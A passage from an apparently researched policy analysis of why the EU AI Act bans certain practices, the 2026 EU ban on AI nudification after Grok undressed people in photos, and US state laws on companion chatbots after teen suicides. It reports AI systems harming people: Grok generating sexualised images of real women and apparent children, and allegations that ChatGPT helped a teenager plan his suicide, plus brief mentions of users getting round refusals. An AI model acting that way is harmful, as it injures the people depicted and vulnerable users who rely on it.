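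The tiers also differ in who judges the risk. According to the academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, whereas legislators assessed the banned practices in advance and for everyone.

### The eight bans

Article 5 of the Act originally banned these practices:

1. Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.
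2. Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same result.
3. Social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did.
4. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.
5. Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting ("scraping") faces from the internet or security cameras.
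6. Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
8. Using live facial recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, for policing in public places, with three exceptions.

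The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that Article 5 bans practices, not technologies. Most of the eight original bans are conditional and apply only if, for example, significant harm is likely or there is no medical purpose. The scraping ban comes closest to being unconditional. The Act as a whole exempts military and national security uses, research before a product reaches the market, and purely personal use by private individuals. According to the independent guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a 2026 amendment brought the number of bans to ten.

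None of the eight is aimed at mass death, which the Act approaches through separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

### How the list changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) had a much shorter list of banned practices. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis of the proposal, counted three types: distorting behaviour, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. ALLAI objected that the ban on manipulation covered only a very rare and narrow set of practices. According to Tech Policy Press' *European Commission proposes "first ever legal framework on AI"*, the Commission reasoned that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults. Existing law was therefore a reason to leave a practice off the list, the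 opposite of what the fourth explanation predicts.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called for stronger bans in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The European Parliament largely supported this in its negotiating position, which it adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) and Pingen's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (2023) list the bans it added. Parliament and the governments of the member states agreed on a text in December 2023. Parliament passed the final law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the adopted text.

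| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned, with exceptions | Banned without exceptions | Banned, with exceptions |
| Facial recognition on recordings | Not banned | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with extra safeguards for police |
| Emotion recognition | Not banned | Banned at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Banned at work and in education |
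| Crime prediction | Not banned | Banned if based on profiling, location or past crimes | Banned if about a person and based solely on profiling or traits |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | Not banned | Banned | Banned, except for labelling lawfully acquired data |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | Not banned | Banned | Banned |

The final Act also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. Of Parliament's additions in the table, only the scraping ban remained essentially unchanged after the negotiations. Negotiators dropped the ban on searching recordings and narrowed the others.

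### Live facial recognition by police

Live facial recognition caused the most open dispute. Negotiators from all seven of Parliament's political groups had agreed on a total ban, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). The Greens strongly supported the ban and claimed credit for it in Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023). Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* describes how the centre-right European People's Party still tried to add exceptions before the final vote. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported for Euronews that Parliament rejected the exceptions and backed the total ban by 335 votes to 235.

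The exceptions came back in the negotiations with governments, whose police forces would otherwise have lost the tool. The talks were private, so the public record shows the outcome but not what each side conceded to reach it.

Under the final text, police may use live identification only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. The third is to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

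Even then, police may not use it unless their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

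The rule on police use of live facial recognition is closer to a licence than to a ban. The Commission gives the example of police installing cameras capable of facial recognition at a city's main railway station. They can install the cameras without a judge's approval, although the system must meet the high-risk requirements. If they then have concrete indications that a terrorist is about to arrive by train, they need a judge's approval to switch on live identification.

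The ban also applies only to using the system for policing. A company may still sell the system as a high-risk product. A charity that looks for missing children on its own initiative may use it under the high-risk rules and data protection law, but needs authorisation to do the same search on behalf of the police.

### Emotion recognition

The Commission left emotion recognition off its original list, but Parliament wanted to ban it in four settings. The final Act bans it in two of them, workplaces and education, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

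The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, give two main reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person expresses them inconsistently. The second is that workers and students have less power than the employer or school that watches them.

Neither reason explains why the ban covers employees but not customers or travellers. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may use the same technology on customers who call. If the software cannot reliably detect anger in an employee, it cannot reliably detect it in a customer either. The imbalance of power is also at least as great when a border guard questions a traveller as when a manager watches a cashier.

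One difference is that police and border agencies belong to the governments that had to approve the text. Governments may also have thought the possible security benefits were larger, but a tool that does not work well offers few benefits anywhere. So the interests of those who would lose the technology seem to explain the gap better than the balance of benefit and harm. The ban on employers using it is harder to explain this way, because employers are well organised too. Perhaps few of them used the technology or expected to miss it.

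Even where the ban on inferring emotions applies, it depends on fine distinctions. According to the Commission, software that detects a pilot's fatigue is legal because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The ban covers software that infers emotions from how a person types, but not from the words they write. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, so an employer cannot rely on it to detect burnout.

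### Predicting crime

Parliament's version of the crime prediction ban would have covered predictions based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The final Act bans only assessments of individuals based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics, such as nationality, debts or type of car. It bans these because, according to its recitals, people should be judged on what they have actually done, a principle close to the presumption of innocence.

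The Commission's examples show that the ban on predicting crime applies only when a prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may not use AI to predict who will become a terrorist solely from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. They probably also may not score children for future violence because a brother or friend has a high score. They may use AI to help investigate two people already suspected of planning an armed robbery because they joined dark-web chats about buying guns. A judge may use a risk tool when deciding whether to hold a suspect before trial, as long as the assessment also rests on objective facts about the case.

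Predictions about places are also outside the ban, so police can still use software to decide which streets to patrol. If the software uses the crime rate of someone's neighbourhood to score that person, it is making a prediction about an individual and may be illegal. An agency cannot escape the ban by adding a token fact to a profile, because the Commission expects any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", though a court would still have to decide how much is enough.

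As with emotion recognition, Parliament got crime prediction onto the list, and negotiations with governments narrowed the ban. The final ban protects people when the only evidence against them is their personal characteristics. If the police have other evidence, the tool is classed as high-risk instead, and a trained person must oversee it.

### The official reason for the bans

The Commission describes the eight practices as violating fundamental rights and Union values "by their inherent nature". The values are human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, and the rights include privacy, non-discrimination, free assembly and the presumption of innocence. These violations resemble the harms that Calabresi and Melamed thought the law could not price. If a practice violates someone's dignity, its usefulness to other people does not make it acceptable.

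The Act doesn't stick to that position, though. Its recitals use ordinary cost-benefit reasoning to justify the exceptions for live facial recognition, stating that the public interest in cases such as a possible attack or a missing child outweighs the risks to fundamental rights.

Protecting fundamental rights, the official reason, also doesn't determine which tier a system belongs in. The high-risk tier exists partly to protect the same rights, and an unfair hiring system can violate equality as badly as a social score. The official reason explains why the EU regulated all these practices, but to explain why it banned only some of them, we have to look at who defended each one, how well lawmakers could define it, and whether the law already forbade it.

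### Defenders, boundaries and precedents

Bans on practices with more defenders tended to be weakened more. Only 28 members voted against Parliament's position as a whole, but 235 opposed the blanket ban on live facial recognition, and the final law restored the exceptions to that ban. Parliament's proposals on emotion recognition and crime prediction were also weakened where they would have restricted police or border agencies. Untargeted scraping mainly benefits companies that sell face databases, and the ban on it passed into law almost unchanged.

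The people a practice harms can also lack defenders. The campaign group Access Now argued in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* that even Parliament's version sacrificed migrants' rights, because it contained no bans specific to AI in migration. Most migrants cannot vote in EU countries, but the evidence does not show that this is why those bans were missing.

Weighing benefit against harm would lead to some of the same results. The case for identifying faces in a crowd to find an abducted child is much stronger than any case for social scoring. The two explanations predict different results mainly for emotion recognition in policing and at borders, so there is little evidence for choosing between them.

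Clear boundaries explain very little about why some practices were banned and others were not. The Commission took about 135 pages to explain eight short bans, and it still says that authorities must judge each case separately. For example, live identification becomes "post" identification after a "significant delay", which the Act does not define. The Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Lawmakers banned practices they could define only roughly, so difficulty of definition cannot by itself explain why a dangerous technology is not on the list.

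Many of the bans had precedents in data protection law. According to the Commission, scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database had no lawful basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its example of a firm that collects photographs from Facebook and YouTube closely resembles Clearview AI, an American company that several European data protection authorities have fined. The law on police data already prohibited profiling that discriminates based on sensitive traits such as race or religion. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that authorities had already enforced the GDPR against some of the practices in Article 5.

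But the GDPR applies to nearly every system that handles personal data, including those in the high-risk tier. A precedent made a ban easier to write and defend, but didn't determine which practices were banned. The limits of EU power had a clearer effect. National security remains the responsibility of member states, so the Act exempts systems used exclusively for it. The bans that restrict police use of biometrics and crime prediction are based on the EU's treaty power over data protection, and Ireland and Denmark are entitled not to apply some of these rules.

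### Exceptions and enforcement

Critics argue that the exceptions leave little of the bans. For live facial recognition, they can point out that cameras stay in place between authorised uses, that national security is exempt, and that it is legal to search recordings afterwards. In one of the Commission's examples, a system films everyone who enters a concert, and after an incident inside, someone runs the footage through identification software when the show is over. The ban does not apply because the identification is not live.

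In the Act's recitals, the governments and Parliament defend the exceptions for live identification as few, narrowly defined and exhaustively listed, and say that each use must be strictly necessary. Governments can also point out that each use needs prior approval, and that any country may keep a stricter rule or not allow live identification at all.

The conditions on live biometric identification are demanding enough that a police force that followed them could not scan crowds routinely. But they do more to delay identification than to prevent it, because an officer who misses a suspect at the station can search the recording later under weaker rules. How often authorities approve live use will matter more than how many exceptions the Act contains. The Act requires national authorities and the Commission to report on this every year.

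The high-risk tier was supposed to cover most of the uses that the exceptions to the bans allow. While the EU postpones the tier's requirements, a shop that reads its customers' emotions faces neither the ban nor the full set of conditions, though data protection law still applies. In 2023, Access Now also complained of a loophole in the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission published its non-binding guidelines. Authorities could enforce the bans from 2 August 2025, but by February 2026 none had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action over a banned practice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Companies may have obeyed, or the practices may have been rare to begin with, but part of the reason is probably that authorities were not ready. Ireland, for example, was still considering a bill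 to divide the work among its central bank, workplace relations body, media regulator and data protection commission.

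## The EU's 2026 ban on AI tools that undress people

In 2026 the EU added two bans to the AI Act's original eight. One covers AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, and the other covers those that make child sexual abuse material. The main purpose of the law that added them was to give companies more time to meet the Act's conditions on high-risk systems. The law is a good test of the competing explanations because the same legislators added bans for some harms and postponed conditions for many others.

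### How a ban got into a simplification law

The Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU technology law, on 19 November 2025. The part on AI proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems and cutting paperwork, and it contained no new bans. An undressing app called DeepNude had already caused a scandal in 2019, and the AI Act had dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels.

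A few weeks later, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or something more revealing, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's maker, xAI, first limited image generation on X to paying users and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. In late January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

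By March, both halves of the EU legislature wanted a ban. The Council, which represents the governments, included one in the text it released on 13 March. Parliament had already approved a similar ban, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal*, which relays a news report. Unlike live facial recognition, these tools had no police use for governments to protect.

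Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and Regulation 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July. The bans applied from 2 December 2026. The regulation delayed the high-risk duties on stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason for the delays, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance.

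Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. Members were voting on the whole package, so those figures do not measure support for the ban. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the package through, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and mentioned only the ban on child abuse material. The other, Michael McNamara, celebrated "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine rights groups urged members to reject the package, although they called the harms behind the bans "real and severe". A member could therefore have voted yes only to get the delay, or voted no while supporting the ban.

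### What the text forbids

The first ban, point (ba), covers selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, it applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular image. The second, point (bb), covers material that EU criminal law already classes as child sexual abuse material. The exceptions are for people with a legal defence, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards.

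The regulation's recitals narrow the first ban by excluding cartoons, physically impossible bodies, and nude pictures of people who do not exist. Retouching an existing nude is legal if it reveals nothing more. The ban also excludes realistic pictures of a partly undressed person whose intimate parts stay covered. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis, so the ban that followed would probably not have applied to those pictures.

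The rule for users is narrower than the rule for sellers. Users break it only if they intend to make the forbidden material, not if they generate it by accident. The AI Act also exempts purely personal use, so if a teenager makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph for himself, criminal law applies to him instead, though the Act still covers the company that supplied the tool.

Paragraph 1a sets out which sellers the bans cover. Nobody may sell a system intended to make the forbidden material. Selling a system with another purpose is illegal only if its design makes such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct observed or reported misuse.

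### Two invented products

Suppose one company sells Peel, an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, and another sells Easel, which draws whatever its users describe and edits any image they upload.

Peel is illegal because of its purpose, which an official can establish from its advertising. It would still be illegal if its maker showed that it keeps pictures private or accepts only adult customers. To make it legal, the maker would have to turn it into a different product, one that few of its customers would want. The recitals allow a system intended for intimate images if it has reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown. A version that undressed only users who had proved that the photograph was of themselves could be legal.

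Whether Easel can legally be sold depends on its safeguards. Suppose it launches without filters, and anyone who uploads a photograph and asks it to remove the clothes gets a nude image. The output is foreseeable, users can reproduce it and nothing prevents it, so selling Easel is illegal. The company then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a program that checks each finished picture. If these measures match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images unlikely enough, Easel can go back on sale, even though its model can still draw naked bodies.

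A month later, a user finds a prompt that gets around the refusals and posts it online. The company must make reasonable corrections, but one successful workaround does not by itself make the product illegal. If another user downloads the model and retrains it on pornography, that probably counts as a significant technical modification, in which case the company would not be responsible for the result.

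| | Peel | Easel |
|---|---|---|
| What makes selling it illegal | Its purpose | Foreseeable, reproducible output and inadequate safeguards |
| What the maker can do | Withdraw it, or rebuild it around proof of consent | Improve the safeguards |
| Type of rule | Prohibition | Conditional obligation worded as a ban |

The EU uses this difference to defend the law. According to the recitals, the bans are a proportionate limit on free expression and business partly because they require only "reasonable and adequate" measures for systems not intended to make such material.

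Classing the duty on Easel's maker as a ban has practical effects. The maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking a ban. The duty also began sooner. If lawmakers had put image generators in the high-risk tier, their makers would have had until December 2027 to comply. But the ban is lighter in one way, because Easel's maker doesn't have to complete the assessment and paperwork that a high-risk system needs before launch.

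### The first days of enforcement

Most of the big products like Peel were still online when the ban took effect, though they should be the easy cases. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that people in at least two EU countries could still open them. The leading sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU. The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that a new user needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free.

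The Austrian Greens state in a press release (Grüne, 2026) that none of the sites tested has effective safeguards. Mantzarlis claims, more cautiously, that nobody can verify the safeguards.

National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and some are barely ready. Austria had not named an authority by 2 December, according to the Greens, and Ireland's was five months old. The Commission has meanwhile asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find the apps, how they keep such tools off their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, not the new ban. The Commission says its guidelines on what the bans mean are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

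In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend going further by requiring payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They argue that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU. These sites have little political influence to resist a ban, but they are also hard to fine.

### Objections from rights groups

EDRi and its partners objected to how the bans were made. The AI Act already lets the Commission propose changes to the list of banned practices every year. Putting the bans into a simplification bill instead skipped the public consultation that might have shown whether a ban was the best instrument. The groups also suspected that a popular ban was making a deregulatory package look like a defence of rights.

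They also warned that a broad ban would lead companies to block lawful material, including consensual adult content and information about sexual health. The final text partly addresses this by exempting consenting adults and people who cannot be identified. Its wording makes consent decisive, which is hard to reconcile with the groups' complaint that it concentrates on identifiable bodies when the real issue is consent. But companies are still likely to block too much. Easel's maker risks a huge fine if its filters are too weak and only some annoyed customers if they are too strong, so it has good reason to refuse a request for an illustration of breastfeeding.

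EDRi, which wants more bans, objects to the choice of harms. Police and border agencies may still use emotion recognition, and companies may still export systems that they cannot sell in the EU. EDRi attributes this to a "selective recognition of harms", which depends on whose experiences attract political and media attention. This is close to the salience explanation of why legislatures ban some things and not others.

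### Why a ban, and why in 2026

The timing supports EDRi's view. The Commission proposed no ban in November 2025, but by March 2026 both Parliament and the governments had one in their drafts. The change in those four months was that a very large number of people had seen the Grok pictures or read about them. Undressing apps were no less useful and no easier to define than before, their makers had no fewer lobbyists, and the criminal law on such images was much the same.

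Salience therefore best explains when the EU acted, although the scandal also showed lawmakers that a mainstream product could do the same damage as an obscure website, and on a larger scale. That new information could reasonably have changed the mind of a legislator with no strong feelings about the pictures. It also helped that a bill to amend the AI Act was already under negotiation, so the ban did not need a law of its own.

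Identifiable victims may have mattered less to the ban than the later campaign suggests. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Forty-six were women, or about one in six of the female members. Only eight members, all women, were shown in manipulated images. Many of the others were named on pages advertising undressing tools, or in search results for pages that no longer existed. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that 60 of them had been targeted, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Greens/EFA's campaign page, *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, makes the harm personal with the words "Your sister, your daughter".

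All of this happened after the EU adopted the law, so it might improve enforcement but cannot explain the ban. A few legislators did have personal experience of the problem, including Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who campaigned for the ban and has been a target of deepfakes.

Disgust does not explain the first ban well, because that ban allows sexual deepfakes if the person shown agrees or does not exist. The recitals refer instead to sexual violence, dignity and lasting psychological harm. Disgust explains the second ban better, because it covers wholly synthetic material in which no real child appears. One stated reason is that such material may normalise sexual violence against children, which is a claim about consequences. Legislators moved by disgust might well have given the same reason, so the text does not show whether disgust motivated them.

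The balance of benefit and harm best explains the form of the law. Peel and Easel can produce the same picture, but Easel has many lawful uses, and only Easel can stay on sale by adding filters. Public anger does not explain this split. Grok, which is much more like Easel than Peel, caused more anger than the small dedicated apps, yet the law is less strict on general tools like Grok.

The split also suits those with political influence. Large companies make general image generators, while the people behind undressing sites are obscure and have few respectable allies. This case cannot show whether usefulness or political influence explains the split, because the useful products also have influential defenders.

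The rest of the package offers more evidence that organised interests mattered. According to EDRi, the main dispute in the final talks was over industrial machinery, and heavy pressure from industry and the German government helped move AI in machines out of the Act's high-risk rules and into separate machinery legislation. EDRi opposed that change and may overstate the role of lobbying. But lawmakers also applied their official reason for the delay unevenly. They postponed the high-risk duties because standards were not ready, then let the bans take effect while the guidelines were still in draft.

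Part of that difference is reasonable. Peel's maker needs no technical standard to stop selling Peel, but a company selling hiring software would struggle to prove that it meets requirements nobody has yet spelled out. Easel's maker is more like the hiring software company. It must match a "state of the art" that the law does not define, and it had just over four months after the law's publication to do so.

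Existing criminal law made the bans easier to justify. The recitals describe the bans as aligned with a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and a 2024 directive on violence against women. The 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise publishing manipulated intimate images without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. But these laws are aimed at people who make or share the material, and banning the sale of the tool went further. The EU did not take that step when it passed the AI Act, although the 2011 directive had by then been in place for more than twelve years.

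### American and British laws on the same harm

The United States also had sympathetic, named victims, but Congress chose different legal measures from the EU's. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make nude pictures of her, and she campaigned for what became the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House of Representatives passed it 409 to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it in May 2025.

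The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so. Publishing them can bring up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban the tools, and someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private does not break it.

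The EU, by contrast, bans the tools but sets no fixed deadline for removing the pictures, as Shultz and colleagues point out. One likely reason for the difference is that American courts, applying the Constitution, treat many limits on making images as limits on speech, and a rule against publishing a particular person's intimate pictures is easier to defend than a rule against software. It is harder to establish whether members of Congress had this in mind.

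UK law covers people who make these images as well as those who publish them. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if it is never published. According to Shultz and colleagues, the UK has also enacted a 48-hour removal rule like the American one.

In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, ministers promised to make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools as well. The Children's Commissioner for England had called for a ban that April. The government chose to add the offence to its Crime and Policing Bill, which already contained an offence covering AI tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers described the new offence as aimed at apps built only to undress people. On that description, it would have covered Peel but not Easel.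 When the Grok pictures spread in January, critics in Parliament objected that the offence would miss general-purpose tools.

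## Chatbots that befriend or counsel people

Since 2024, parents have gone to court and to Congress with the names, photographs and chat logs of children who killed themselves after long conversations with a companion chatbot. US state legislatures have passed many laws in response, but most of these laws set conditions on the chatbots instead of banning them. This suggests that named victims are not always enough to lead legislatures to ban a product.

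### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had close business ties to it. Her complaint alleges that her son had become intensely attached to one of these characters and that Character.AI had designed its product to keep children talking.

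Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations about suicide with OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages without stopping the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in a court filing that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Politicians often repeat the families' allegations as fact. Senator Padilla's office, for example, states that Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

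Liability works better here than for the pollution cases that Dewees described, because a family with a chat log can show who said what and when. The company can still argue that a suicide has many causes. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several of the lawsuits. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* mentions the settlement in support of new legislation. Levy's (2026) *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults.

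### Two bills on one governor's desk

In September 2025, a few weeks after the Raine family sued, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide on both by mid-October.

SB 243 passed by 33 votes to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. They must publish this protocol and report on it to the state every year. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

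AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges (Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Critics quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) objected that the bill would also have required chatbots to be factually accurate, which would have left companies and regulators to decide what was true.

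SB 243 and AB 1064 both contained a conditional prohibition. The suicide rule in SB 243 forbids a company to let a chatbot talk to anyone unless the company maintains a protocol. AB 1064's condition was harder to meet, because any company can write a protocol but nobody knows how to show that a large language model is incapable of saying something. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, and children have 20 million conversations with it each week. Its maker can then foresee about 20 harmful conversations a week. Under AB 1064, the company would probably have had to exclude children, however good its safeguards were. The EU's nudification ban, by contrast, lets the maker of a general image tool stay on the market if its safeguards are reasonable.

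Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064 within hours. In his veto message, he supported the bill's aim but warned that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He added that "it is imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems".

This argument is about lost benefits, so it fits the first of the five explanations. A coalition led by CCIA (2025), a technology trade group, had also asked for the veto, arguing that the bill's definitions were vague and its standard for what a company should know was unreasonable. Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on "a relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Newsom may have believed his stated reason and also welcomed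 the industry's approval, and the veto alone cannot show which mattered more.

### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work on a new bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Senate's final vote was 39 to 0. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, coauthored the law, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

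Adam's Law covers much the same conduct as AB 1064 but imposes conditional obligations. From July 2027, before releasing a new chatbot that children may use, a company must assess the risks to them and take measures that reasonably reduce those risks. By default, a child may talk to the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The company must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from, among other things, encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in the child, or flattering the child excessively (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026)). The same standard applies to sexual material, so this part of the law is no stricter about the content most likely to disgust voters.

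If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Independent auditors must check compliance starting in 2029, or in 2032 for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Penalties reach $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

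An earlier, stricter version would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages. The successive digests at CalMatters show that neither provision is in the final law. They do not record who asked for the provisions to be removed, but removing them made the law easier for companies to accept.

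Adam's Law may still keep some children off chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, and that a company that excludes minors avoids most of the other duties. For a small company with few young users, excluding minors may be the cheapest way to comply.

### Bans elsewhere

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most also require "reasonable measures" to protect minors.

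Connecticut went further, with a rule much like the one Newsom had vetoed. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law in June 2026. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of encouraging self-harm or causing various other harms (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026)). Families can sue over violations of the rules on minors (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)).

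New York followed on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on twelve categories of "unsafe" features in companions for minors. The banned features include flattery, claims to have a relationship with the user, and statements framed as the AI's personal opinions, according to a summary by Fox Rothschild. Companions without these features can stay on sale. The Business Council of New York State had argued that an earlier draft covered homework tools, accessibility software and customer service bots, and that none of these pose the same dangers (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*). The version that passed applies to companions that respond adaptively over time.

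The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors outright and make it a crime for companies to let chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Adam Raine's parents and Megan Garcia testified to senators in 2025 (eWeek, *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*). Bereaved parents also attended on 30 April 2026, when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Josh Hawley, the Republican who leads the bill, said it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

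The bill then slowed. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a rival bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, based on safeguards and parental controls (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). The House passed its package on children's online safety that month, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

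| Measure | Main rule for minors | Type of rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Disclosure, break reminders, suicide protocol | Mostly disclosure and conditional obligation | Signed October 2025 |
| AB 1064 (California) | No companions unless not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Conditional prohibition | Vetoed October 2025 |
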